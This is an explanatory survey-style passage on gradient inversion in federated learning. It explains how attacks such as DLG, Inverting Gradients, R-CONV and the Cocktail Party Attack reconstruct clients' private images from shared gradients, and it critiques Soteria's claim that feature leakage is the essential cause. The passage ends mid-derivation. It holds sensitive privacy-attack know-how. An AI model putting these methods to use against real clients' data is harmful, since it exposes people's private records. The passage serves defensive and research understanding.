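# Feature leakage in gradient inversion, and defences such as Soteria that perturb intermediate representations

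## Federated learning and reconstruction from shared gradients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client computes how the model should change to fit its own data and sends only that update to a central server, which averages the updates and sends out the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They presented privacy as one of its benefits, arguing that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less, though they conceded in a footnote that attacks on individual training examples remained possible.

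In federated learning, an observer who sees a client's gradient updates can often reconstruct the training images behind them, which is called gradient inversion. One explanation is that the gradients reveal the intermediate features the network computes from those images, so defences such as Soteria alter those features before the client shares its update.

### One round of training

A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. The gradient g is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. Each training step moves the weights w a small distance against the gradient, to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

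In each round of federated learning, the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model weights. Each client trains on its own data and sends back an update. The server averages the updates, counting those from clients with more examples more heavily, and starts the next round from the result.

How much training a client does before reporting matters a great deal for privacy. In federated SGD, the simplest version, the client computes one gradient over its data and sends it. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the client makes E passes over its n examples in small batches of size B, updating its own copy of the weights after each batch, and sends back the final weights after E·n/B steps. McMahan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each client held 500 training images and made five passes in batches of 50,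 so it took 50 steps per round. FedAvg reached 82% accuracy after 630 rounds, while federated SGD needed 6,600. Communication is usually the bottleneck, so this saving is a strong reason to use FedAvg.

With federated SGD, the server receives a gradient computed at the weights it sent. With FedAvg, it receives updated weights, and can only subtract them from the weights it sent. The result is the learning rate η times the sum of many gradients, and all but the first were computed at weights the server never received.

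### A small classifier

ConvBig, a network from Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues' *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021), sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. It is a convenient example because they later used it to attack Soteria.

| Stage | Values that come out | Weights, with biases |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 | none |
| Convolution with 32 filters, ReLU, pooling | 32 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 | 896 |
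| Convolution with 64 filters, ReLU, pooling | 64 × 9 × 9 = 5,184 | 2,112 |
| First fully connected layer, ReLU | 2,000 | 10,370,000 |
| Second fully connected layer, ReLU | 1,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Third fully connected layer | 10 class scores | 10,010 |

A layer is one stage of the computation. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Because it reuses these weights at every position, the first convolution needs only 896 of them. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output. It multiplies its input vector r by a matrix W and adds a vector of biases b, so the output is Wr + b. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and pooling averages neighbouring values to shrink the grid.

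The values a network computes at an intermediate layer are its representation of the input, and each value is a feature. In ConvBig, the representation entering the first fully connected layer has 5,184 features.

One image therefore produces a gradient of about 12.4 million numbers, or roughly 4,000 for each of the 3,072 unknown pixel values. The pixels can still be hard to recover, because the gradient depends on them non-linearly, and a non-linear system with more equations than unknowns is not necessarily easy to solve.

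### Gradient matching

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, attacked the system by trial and error. Their method, DLG for short, adjusts a made-up input until its gradient resembles the one the client sent:

1. Start with a trial image x′ of random noise and a random trial label y′.
2. Run x′ through the model, using the weights the client used, and compute the gradient of the loss against y′.
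3. Measure the distance between this trial gradient and the observed one.
4. Compute how that distance changes with each pixel of x′ and each entry of y′, and nudge them so that it shrinks. The weights stay fixed.
5. Return to step 2 until the distance stops falling, and keep x′ as the reconstruction.

Written as an objective, with ∇W the observed gradient and ∇W′ the gradient of the trial pair, DLG looks for

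minimum over x′, y′ of ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two gradients, entry by entry. Step 4 takes the derivative of something that is already a derivative, so the network must be smooth. Zhu and colleagues accordingly replaced ReLU, which has a kink at zero, with the smooth sigmoid function. They also removed the strides, the jumps by which a filter skips positions.

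Deep Leakage from Gradients tested its attack, DLG, on a 56-layer network with random, untrained weights, using handwritten digits, house numbers, faces and the small photographs of CIFAR-100. The mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed below 0.03 on all four collections, while that of an earlier method based on a generative network exceeded 0.2. Batches were harder to reconstruct because a batch's gradient is an average that keeps no record of the order of the images, so many arrangements fit equally well and the search has trouble settling on one. Updating one trial image at a time helped, but DLG still worked only for batches of up to eight images and resolutions of up to 64×64.

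DLG's search also often settled on the wrong label. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed in *iDLG* that the label can be read directly from the gradient. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the last layer's gradient has one row per class, and the row for the true class has the opposite sign from all the others. In their tests, this method found the correct label every time, while DLG found it 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. In this form, the method needs a gradient from a single example. Many later attacks assume the label is known.

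The other standard objective comes from Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*. They reasoned that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits the image, while its direction carries the information about what the image is. So they compared directions only, by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and added a mild preference for smooth pictures:

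minimum over x′ of 1 − ⟨∇W′, ∇W⟩ / (‖∇W′‖ ‖∇W‖) + α·TV(x′)

The pixels of x′ must stay between 0 and 1. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle. The constant α sets its weight. Total variation is a very simple image prior, an assumption about what natural images look like.

Geiping and colleagues reported the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels. For pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 is 20 dB, and every further 10 dB means a tenfold smaller error. On the small, smooth, untrained network from the DLG tests, squared distance averaged 46 dB and the cosine objective 18 dB. On a deeper, more realistic residual network, the cosine objective did better, with 20 dB against 10 before training and 14 against 7 after it. When they tested the parts of their method on another trained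 network, replacing the cosine with squared distance lowered PSNR by 5 dB, and dropping total variation barely changed it. Returning to DLG's search procedure caused the largest drop, 15 dB, so part of the cosine objective's apparent advantage comes from a better optimiser.

They also recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs, at much higher resolution, from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network. When they used the averaged gradient of 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few were clear enough to identify the object.

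### What the attacker may do

All of this assumes a passive attacker, often called "honest but curious", which is a server or eavesdropper that reads the updates but follows the protocol and does not alter the model. An active attacker changes the architecture or the weights it sends out so that the clients' updates reveal more, which makes reconstruction nearly trivial. For example, the server can put a fully connected layer at the front of the network. But Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that clients who inspect the model they receive may notice such changes.

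Passive attackers differ in what they know. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, ranks assumptions about this knowledge by how easily a server could meet them. The weakest assumption is that the server knows the model, the gradient, the size of the images and how many of them the client used, all of which it has anyway. Next is general knowledge, such as the smoothness of photographs. Knowing the kind of data the client holds, or its learning rate and batch size, is a stronger assumption because clients don't have to disclose either.

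Du and colleagues also object that much of the literature assumes a client puts all its data into a single batch and takes one step. How much this matters depends on the attack. Geiping and colleagues rebuilt an image just as well after 100 local steps as after one, but they attacked a single image with a learning rate of 0.0001, and their attack replayed the client's steps, which requires knowing how the client trained. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, tested a harder case on CIFAR-100, using a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Inverting Gradients, used as a single-step attack, reached 15.0 dB after 100 local steps and 12.3 dB after 250. Their own attack guesses a curve between the weights the server sent and those it got back, and averages the trial gradient at seven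 points along the curve. It reached 26.5 dB after 100 steps and 23.2 dB after 250. Taking several local steps therefore hinders an attacker, but less than results from older attacks suggested.

### Scoring a reconstruction

MSE and PSNR compare images pixel by pixel, so they are a poor guide to what a person would see. If a bird moves a few pixels to the left, almost every pixel along its outline is wrong, but it is still obviously the same bird. Geiping and colleagues found that their reconstructions from the trained residual network looked better than those from the untrained one, although the average PSNR was about 6 dB lower. Training had usually included shifted and cropped copies of the images, and the reconstructions tended to put objects in the wrong place or show them twice.

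Squared error can also understate visible differences. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, give the example of blur, which greatly changes how a picture looks but causes only a small squared error.

Two other scores are designed to do better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure. A higher score means the images are closer, and identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), introduced by Zhang and colleagues, measures how far apart the two images' features are in an image-recognition network, so a lower score means the images are closer. They tested and calibrated it on 484,000 human judgments about small image patches.

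LPIPS is calibrated on people's judgements of which of two patches looks closer to a third, which is a different task from judging whether a private photograph has leaked. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, attacked 14 classifiers with Inverting Gradients on CIFAR-100 and asked five people per reconstruction to name what it showed. They then ranked the classifiers by how often people succeeded, and again by each score. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A model that looks safer on these scores may therefore leak images that people recognise more often. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, likewise found that a reconstruction can reveal what a picture is about even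 when its PSNR and SSIM are low. A low PSNR is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, unless the pictures are also unrecognisable.

### Where the private information sits

The obvious defence is to add noise to the whole gradient. Zhu and colleagues tried this on a model that classified CIFAR-100 with 76.3% accuracy. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 reduced accuracy to 73.3%, and DLG still recovered the images with some artefacts. A variance of 0.01 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 45.3%. Setting the smallest entries of the gradient to zero seemed to protect the images with less loss of accuracy, and DLG's reconstructions became unrecognisable once more than about 20% of the entries were zeroed. However, Yue and colleagues later used a stronger attack to reconstruct images from gradients compressed in this way.

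Perturbing every gradient entry may harm training more than necessary, because most entries may have little to do with the image. A defender who knew which entries reveal the image could perturb only those and leave the rest for training. In ConvBig, the two convolutional layers, which are closest to the pixels, account for about 3,000 of the 12.4 million gradient entries, while the first fully connected layer accounts for more than 10 million. Choosing which layer to perturb depends on which gradients an attacker needs to reconstruct the image.

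## The gradient of a fully connected layer contains the layer's input

If a client computes its gradient from a single image, an attacker can find the input of any fully connected layer without gradient matching, by dividing one part of that layer's gradient by another. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, warned that joint training leaks data to an honest-but-curious server in this way, and proposed encryption as the remedy. Geiping and colleagues later extended the result to networks with any architecture and loss function.

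### One image

As before, the layer turns its input r into the output z = Wr + b. The layer's output errors δᵢ = ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ are the rates at which the loss ℓ changes with each output zᵢ, and they depend on the label and every later layer.

The weight Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i. It affects the loss only through zᵢ, which changes with it at the rate rⱼ. The bias bᵢ also affects the loss only through zᵢ, which changes with it at the rate 1. By the chain rule,

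∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ rⱼ  and  ∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = δᵢ

The weight gradient is therefore δrᵀ, the outer product of the errors and the input. Row i of this matrix is r multiplied by δᵢ, which is also the gradient of bias i. The client sends the bias gradient too, so dividing row i by δᵢ gives r.

For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs might have the input r = (2, 0, 1) and output errors of 0.3 and −0.5.

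| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Row divided by bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | (0.6, 0, 0.3) | 0.3 | (2, 0, 1) |
| Output 2 | (−1.0, 0, −0.5) | −0.5 | (2, 0, 1) |

The calculation does not use W, b or any other layer of the network. Multiplying the whole gradient by a learning rate does not change the result, because the factor cancels. A ReLU that sets an output to zero also makes its error zero, which leaves a row of zeros in the weight gradient, but the attacker needs only one output with a non-zero error.

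The weight gradient of ConvBig's first fully connected layer has 10,368,000 entries, all determined by 7,184 numbers (5,184 inputs and 2,000 output errors). Every active output provides another copy of the layer's input r. *R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020) points out that an attacker can average these copies to reduce noise that the client has added to its gradient.

They also note that removing the layer's biases prevents the division. Every row of the weight gradient is still a multiple of r, however, so only the scale is missing. *Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2021) gives a formula for the scale that works if the attacker has already found the error passed back from the next layer.

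If the fully connected layer comes first in the network, r is the image itself, so an active attacker who inserts such a layer at the front has little left to do. Image classifiers normally put these layers at the end, where r is the output of the convolutional layers, and the attacker still has to reconstruct the image from those features. Geiping and colleagues conclude that reconstructing an image from a gradient is easier than reconstructing it from the last convolutional layer's features, because anyone who has the gradient can compute those features and also has the rest of the gradient.

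The division doesn't isolate individual input values in a convolutional layer, because each filter weight acts at many positions in the image and its gradient is a sum over all of them. Zhu and colleagues argued for the same limit on the grounds that a convolutional layer has far more features than weights. ConvBig's second convolution, for example, receives 8,192 values but has only 2,112 gradient entries.

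### Several images at once

If the batch also contains a second image, with input (0, 4, 1) and output errors −0.1 and 0.2, the client sends the average of the two gradients. The table shows their sum, which gives the same quotients because the factor of one half cancels.

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Row divided by bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | (0.6, −0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | (3, −2, 1) |
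| Output 2 | (−1.0, 0.8, −0.3) | −0.3 | (3.33, −2.67, 1) |

The first row now gives (3, −2, 1), which matches neither input. It equals 1.5 × (2, 0, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 4, 1), where 1.5 and −0.5 are the two images' shares of the bias gradient, 0.3/0.2 and −0.1/0.2. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) gives the general rule that, for a batch, the quotient is a combination of the inputs. An attacker can tell that the recovery has failed here, because the two rows disagree and a feature that has passed through a ReLU can't be negative.

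A row of the gradient does not always mix the images in a batch. If the second image had left output 1 inactive, its error there would have been zero, and the first row would still have given (2, 0, 1) exactly. How well a batch protects its images therefore depends on how much their errors overlap in the same rows, though later attacks can separate even large batches with heavy overlap.

### Why few classes per client keep the rows apart

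Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) argued in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* that the features of different images often overlap little in federated learning gradients. A phone or a hospital may hold only a few kinds of image, and they reasoned that images of different classes tend to leave their features in different rows of the gradient.

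The batch gradient is a sum of one part per class. Images of the same class have similar errors and similar features, so the part for class c is roughly the outer product of the class's average error and its average features r̄. A row of the gradient that receives a large error from only one class is therefore close to a multiple of that class's average features.

In the last layer, for example, the error at each wrong class under cross-entropy loss is the probability the network assigned to it, and the error at the true class is its probability minus 1. If an untrained ten-class network gives every class a probability of 0.1, a picture of a cat produces an error of −0.9 at the cat output and 0.1 at each of the other nine.

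If half the batch is cats and half is dogs, the cat row of the gradient is −0.45 r̄(cat) + 0.05 r̄(dog), which is almost a scaled copy of the cat features. The row for each absent class is 0.05 r̄(cat) + 0.05 r̄(dog). These rows have much smaller norms, so the server can also tell which classes the client holds.

If the batch contains equal numbers of all ten classes, the cat row becomes −0.09 r̄(cat) plus 0.01 times the average features of each of the other nine. Those nine coefficients sum to 0.09, so the row is proportional to the difference between the average cat features and the average features of the other classes. The bias gradient is exactly zero, so the row cannot be divided by it.

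### Inferring the features class by class

Sun and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that starts at the last layer and works backwards:

1. Measure the length of every row in the last layer's update and pick out those that are much longer than the rest. Their positions show which classes the client holds.
2. For each of these classes, take the row itself as an estimate of the features entering the last layer. The scale remains unknown.
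3. Go back one layer. The features just estimated are this layer's outputs, so find the M largest of them, where M is a number the attacker chooses.
4. Average the rows that belong to those M outputs. The result is an estimate of the features entering this layer, again without the scale.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the first fully connected layer.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on the guess that an output responding strongly to a class has a row consisting mostly of that class's features, but an output that responds strongly to cats may respond to dogs as well. Mistakes can also build up, because the choice of rows in each layer depends on the features estimated for the layer after it.

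Sun and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with a network of two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They simulated 100 devices, ten of which were chosen at random to train in each round. Each device held 20 images from each of two classes, so the data were non-IID, meaning that their distribution differed between devices. In an IID version, run for comparison, each device held more of the classes. The table gives the correlation between the true and inferred features, averaged over devices and 200 rounds. A correlation of 1 means the two match up to scale and a constant shift.

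| Data | Local passes | Batch size | First fully connected layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes per device | 1 | 32 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes per device | 1 | 16 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Two classes per device | 1 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Two classes per device | 5 | 32 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Two classes per device | 10 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| IID | 1 | 32 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

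Under the best conditions for the attacker, the inferred features are almost perfect, but more local training makes them less accurate. With 40 images and batches of 32, ten passes take about 20 steps, and the correlation drops to between 0.70 and 0.82. McMahan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 clients took 50 steps per round, more than any device in this test. Sun and colleagues defend using so few images and steps by arguing that real devices often hold little data and train briefly.

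The class mix matters more than the amount of training. With IID data, the correlation was at most 0.48 even after a single pass. It was lowest in the last layer, at 0.18, which fits the calculation above, in which a class's own features cancel against those of the other classes. Two classes per device is therefore a favourable case for the attacker, and the test included no mixes between two classes and IID.

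The 0.99 also applies only to class averages, because the true features in this comparison are averaged over all of a device's images of one class. Each device here has 20 images of each class, so the server learns what the device's cat images have in common. That may well be private, but an average over 20 photographs does not determine any one of them. For single images, the stronger evidence is the exact division, which needs a gradient from one image or a row that only one image activates.

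### From the features to the image

Sun and colleagues then tested whether existing attacks use these features. They ran DLG on CIFAR-10 with the whole gradient, with only the gradients of the convolutional layers, and with only the features inferred by their algorithm. The network had one convolutional layer of twelve 5×5 filters followed by one fully connected layer with ten outputs.

DLG failed with the convolutional gradients alone. With the inferred features, it reconstructed the image about as well as with the whole gradient. Sun and colleagues compared the reconstructions by eye and reported no MSE or PSNR.

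This result is largely due to the network's small size. Each filter has 75 weights across the three colour channels, plus a bias, so the twelve filters produce 912 gradient entries, while the image has 3,072 unknown pixel values. Geiping and colleagues observe that when the gradient has fewer entries than the image has pixels, reconstruction is at least as hard as recovering an image from incomplete data. DLG had no image prior to make up for the missing data, so it would probably have failed here even if the convolutional gradients of other networks contain enough information to reconstruct the input. Sun and colleagues later tested their defence on a nine-convolution network with more than two million convolutional weights, but they did not repeat the comparison there.

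The small network also made the features unusually informative, because only one convolution separates them from the pixels. A 5×5 filter that moves one pixel at a time has 28 × 28 positions on a 32×32 image, so twelve filters would produce 9,408 features, about three times the number of pixel values. Each feature is a weighted sum of 75 pixel values passed through an activation function. Features from deeper layers are harder to invert. Geiping and colleagues note that, depending on the layer, earlier work on inverting features could recover an image's general composition and main colours, but the result was only similar to the original.

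### The argument for an "essential cause"

From these two experiments, Sun and colleagues concluded that the leak of representations is the "essential cause" of privacy leakage in federated learning. Sun, Li and colleagues, in *Soteria*, the version they published in 2021, repeated both the experiments and the claim. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The gradient of a fully connected layer reveals the features entering that layer.
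2. Those features are enough to reconstruct the image.
3. The gradients of the convolutional layers, without the features, are not enough.
4. So the leak of features is the essential cause of reconstruction.

The most secure claim is that the gradient reveals the features. It is a theorem for a single image, and a good approximation for class averages when a client has few classes and trains briefly. It covers only fully connected layers. Sun and colleagues wrote that their analysis extends naturally to other types of layer, but they left convolutional layers to future work.

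The evidence that the features are enough to reconstruct the image comes from one small network, with results judged by eye, and the claim becomes less certain as the number of layers between the features and the pixels grows. Even if it held for every network, it would only show that an attacker who has the features can find the image. "Essential" implies that an attacker without them cannot, and a defence that hides the features relies on this. The only evidence for it is that DLG fails with convolutional gradients.

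An attack's failure to reconstruct an input is weak evidence that the gradient lacks the information needed to do so. Sun and colleagues ran DLG with L-BFGS. Geiping and colleagues found that this optimiser often fails because of a bad starting image, so they gave it 16 restarts in their own comparison. Zhu and Blaschko likewise describe attacks of this kind as sensitive to initialisation and prone to fail. A better optimiser, an image prior or a wider network might have changed Sun and colleagues' result.

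*R-CONV* (Eltaras, Savino and colleagues, 2024) shows that convolutional gradients also contain usable information about the input, which an attacker can extract without any search. The attack first applies the division to the fully connected layer to get r. The bias gradient gives the errors δ at that layer's output, and multiplying them by the transposed weights, Wᵀδ, gives the errors at its input. If the convolution uses ReLU, the positive entries of r show which of its outputs were active, so the attacker now knows the error at every output of the convolution.

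With the errors known, the gradient of each filter weight becomes a linear equation in the layer's input. Take a 2×2 filter sliding over a 3×3 input with values x₁ to x₉, numbered row by row. The filter has four positions, with errors e₁ to e₄, and the gradient of its top-left weight is

e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + e₃x₄ + e₄x₅

The errors are known, so the x values are the only unknowns. Each filter gives four such equations, so three filters give twelve equations for nine unknowns, which is normally enough to solve for the whole input. The attack then repeats this for the previous layer. Eltaras and colleagues found that in some layers it could succeed with less than 5% of the equations that earlier analyses had considered necessary. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to larger images and small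 batches.

R-CONV is only partly a counterexample. It recovers the pixels from the convolutional gradients, which refutes the idea that those gradients are harmless. But it starts from the features in the fully connected layer, as Sun and colleagues would expect, so it does not show that convolutional gradients suffice by themselves.

The same kind of test can also support the opposite conclusion. GradSec, described in *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022), keeps the gradients of chosen layers inside a secure part of the device's processor. Its developers ran a DLG-type attack on a CIFAR-100 network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, deleting the gradients of the protected layers. Hiding the first convolutional layers, especially the second, left the attacker with a blurry image far from the original. The attacker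 could still see the fully connected layer's gradient, and for a single image each row of that gradient would have been a multiple of the 768 features entering the layer.

By Sun and colleagues' reasoning, this result would mean that the early convolutional gradients are the essential cause of the leak, and GradSec's developers did advise defenders to protect the first convolutional layers. Each group removed a different part of the gradient, saw one attack fail, and concluded that the leak was in the part it had removed, so they can't both be right that the rest is safe.

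*Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (2021) compares layers by how sensitive their gradients are to changes in the input, a measure that doesn't depend on one particular attack. The most sensitive gradients are in the first layers of the network, not the fully connected layers at the end. For latent information, meaning attributes that an attacker might infer about the data, the risk is greatest in the first or second fully connected layer. High sensitivity doesn't guarantee that an attacker can exploit it, but the result suggests that the riskiest layer depends on what the attacker wants to learn.

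A defence based on this diagnosis must also assume that hiding the features in one layer's gradient hides them everywhere. The division gives a reason to doubt this. If a client protects only the first fully connected layer of ConvBig, the second still has an ordinary gradient, and for a single image dividing its rows gives all 2,000 of its input features exactly. Those features are computed from the ones the client tried to hide, using weights the server knows. Soteria alters the features in the gradient of a single layer, and Balunović and colleagues later reconstructed images almost perfectly by ignoring that layer's gradient.

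## Attacks that recover the features first and the image second

If images leak mainly through their features, an attacker should do better by recovering those features explicitly than by matching the whole gradient at once. Several passive attacks do this in two steps. The attacker first separates the features of the individual images, which are mixed together in the gradient of a fully connected layer. Then, for each image, the attacker searches for a picture that produces the same features in the network, a step called feature inversion. These attacks are the strongest support for the feature-leakage account, because some of them work on batches of hundreds of images, where gradient matching mostly fails.

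### Undoing the mixture

For a batch of B images, the weight gradient of a fully connected layer is, apart from a factor of 1/B,

G = δ₁r₁ᵀ + δ₂r₂ᵀ + … + δ_B r_Bᵀ = AR

where each row of R holds one image's features and each column of A holds one image's output errors. The attacker knows G but neither A nor R. Every row of G is a weighted sum of the B feature vectors, so the attacker can get the features back by finding the right B weighted sums of the rows, which takes about B × B unknown numbers. Gradient matching has to find every pixel. For 64 colour images of 64×64 pixels, that means 786,432 unknowns instead of 4,096.

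Many different pairs A and R have the same product. For any invertible B × B matrix M, AM⁻¹ and MR give the same gradient as A and R. The attacker therefore needs some additional fact about the features or the errors to identify the correct pair.

*SPEAR* (2024) exploits the zeros that ReLU produces in the errors of inactive outputs, which make up about half of all outputs in an untrained network. A correct guess at one image's column of A therefore has zeros in about half its entries, while a wrong guess blends several columns and has far fewer. The attacker generates guesses by picking B − 1 rows at random and solving for the combination that is zero in all of them, then keeps the guesses with enough zeros. The attack exactly recovered ImageNet batches of up to about 25 images, in around a minute per batch, from fully connected networks up to 2,000 neurons wide. The computation required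 grows exponentially with the batch size, but *SPEAR++* (2025) reduces it with a more efficient search.

An attacker can also use the mixture without separating it into individual features. Bouros and Liavas restrict the search to images whose features at each fully connected layer fit the combinations found in the gradient. They found that moderately overestimating the batch size generally preserved or improved the reconstructions, so the attacker doesn't need to know it exactly.

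### The Cocktail Party Attack

Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Cocktail Party Attack*, treat the gradient like recordings from several microphones at a party, each of which picks up all the guests' voices at different volumes. The classic way to separate the voices is independent component analysis (ICA), which relies on the fact that mixing signals tends to make their values look more Gaussian. For a network with convolutional layers, the attack works as follows:

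1. Take the weight gradient of a fully connected layer, centre it and rescale it so that its rows are uncorrelated.
2. Start with a random B × B unmixing matrix U. Each row of U gives one weighted sum of the gradient rows, which is a candidate feature vector.
3. Adjust U so that the candidates look as non-Gaussian as possible, contain many zeros and have entries of only one sign, as the outputs of a ReLU would. A penalty keeps the rows of U from becoming alike.
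4. For each candidate, start with a random image and adjust it until its own features point in the same direction, with total variation as the image prior.

In a test on a fully connected network, where the recovered vectors are the images themselves, removing the penalty in step 3 raised LPIPS from 0.081 to 0.546, because the attack then recovered the same image several times. Removing total variation raised it to 0.368, and removing the non-Gaussian term, the core idea of ICA, raised it only to 0.092. Total variation favours smoothness, which can't help separate features because they aren't pictures, so the attacker has to rely on their zeros and common sign instead.

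Kariyappa and colleagues tested the attack on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier with three fully connected layers at the end, trained on ImageNet. In most cases, the recovered features had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the true ones, and they got only slightly worse in larger batches. The table gives the average LPIPS of the resulting images over five batches of each size. In the table, gradient matching refers to Geiping and colleagues' method.

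| Attack | 32 images | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 0.536 | 0.594 | 0.609 | 0.652 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Features, then image | 0.483 | 0.493 | 0.479 | 0.495 | 0.507 | 0.509 |
| Features, then image, with gradient matching added | 0.392 | 0.430 | 0.423 | 0.469 | out of memory | out of memory |

Attacking through the features works almost as well as the batch grows, which is good evidence that they are the easiest route to the images. The last row complicates the claim that they are the "essential cause" of the leak, because adding the rest of the gradient improved the images at every batch size that fitted in memory. The gradient therefore contains usable information that the attack did not get from the features alone. The reconstructions are also far from exact copies, with an LPIPS near 0.5. Since the recovered features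 are near-perfect, much of the remaining error probably comes from feature inversion, and Kariyappa and colleagues expect that step to be harder in networks with fewer features.

The attack needs at least as many neurons in the layer as there are images in the batch. Many newer classifiers have only one fully connected layer, with one output per class, so on CIFAR-10 the attacker would have just ten rows to work with. Kariyappa and colleagues tuned the attack's settings on a batch of known images, which a real attacker would have to find elsewhere.

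The only defence they tested was Gaussian noise on the gradient, using batches of eight and a two-layer fully connected network. They scaled the gradient to length 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to every entry, which raised LPIPS from 0.082 to 0.474. A standard deviation of 0.001 raised it to 0.721. The network has about 3.2 million weights, so the larger noise is nearly twice as long as the gradient and would hurt almost any attack. The smaller noise is only about 18% as long as the gradient, so its effect suggests that separation by ICA is fairly fragile.

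### Good features do not always give good images

Zhang, Chen and Li (2022), in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, tested both steps on more networks, and their results give less support to the idea that features are enough. Their attack needs no unmixing matrix. Like Sun and colleagues' algorithm, it estimates the features from the last layer's row for each class. It assumes that no two images in the batch have the same label, so each row mostly reflects a single image.

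This works badly on a well-trained network. If the network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.95, the image's coefficient in its row is only −0.05, and small contributions from 255 other images can swamp it. The attack works better under adversarial training, in which the client trains on images it has slightly altered to make the network misclassify them. Adversarial training produces a more robust model but keeps the correct class's probability low, and at a probability of 0.3 the coefficient is −0.7.

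Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the features of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, placing each in five random batches and keeping its best result. With batches of 256 and an 18-layer residual network, they recovered about 3,500 feature vectors almost perfectly from the adversarially trained model and fewer than 1,000 from the ordinary one. Across adversarially trained architectures, the number recovered ranged from about 1,000 to 4,000.

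Feature inversion then produced recognisable objects on the adversarially trained models, often with accurate detail. On a 50-layer residual network, LPIPS averaged 0.442 at a batch size of 256, compared with 0.484 for an earlier gradient-matching attack at a batch size of eight. On the ordinary models, feature inversion produced only patterns that revealed almost nothing about the photographs. Poorly recovered features explain part of that failure, but earlier work had already found that inverting ordinary networks' features gives meaningless noise. An 18-layer residual network reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 features, and many different inputs can give nearly the same features.

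So the second premise of Sun and colleagues' argument, that the features are enough to reconstruct the image, depends on the network. It looks sound for features close to the pixels, moderately sound for VGG-16, and weak for the last features of an ordinary residual network. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, since a client that trains normally already leaks features that are hard to invert.

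The requirement of distinct labels is also harder to meet than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues argue that it generally holds when the batch is much smaller than the number of classes, and give 256 images and 1,000 classes as an example. But in a random batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 23% of the images will share a class with another. A client that holds only two classes can't meet the requirement with any batch larger than two.

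### A proof for wide networks

The attacks on VGG-16 and residual networks succeed in tests but come with no guarantee. Wang, Lee and Lei (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, proved that a single gradient is enough to identify a whole batch under certain conditions. They start with a network of one hidden layer with m neurons, whose incoming weights w₁ to w_m are random Gaussian numbers. The gradient of the weight leaving neuron j is

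gⱼ = ρ₁σ(wⱼ·x₁) + … + ρ_B σ(wⱼ·x_B)

where σ is the activation function and ρᵢ measures how wrong the prediction for image i was. The server knows every wⱼ, so each gⱼ is like one random measurement of the batch. Wang and colleagues multiply each measurement by a particular cubic polynomial in wⱼ and average over all the neurons. In a wide network, the average comes close to

λ₁ x₁⊗x₁⊗x₁ + … + λ_B x_B⊗x_B⊗x_B

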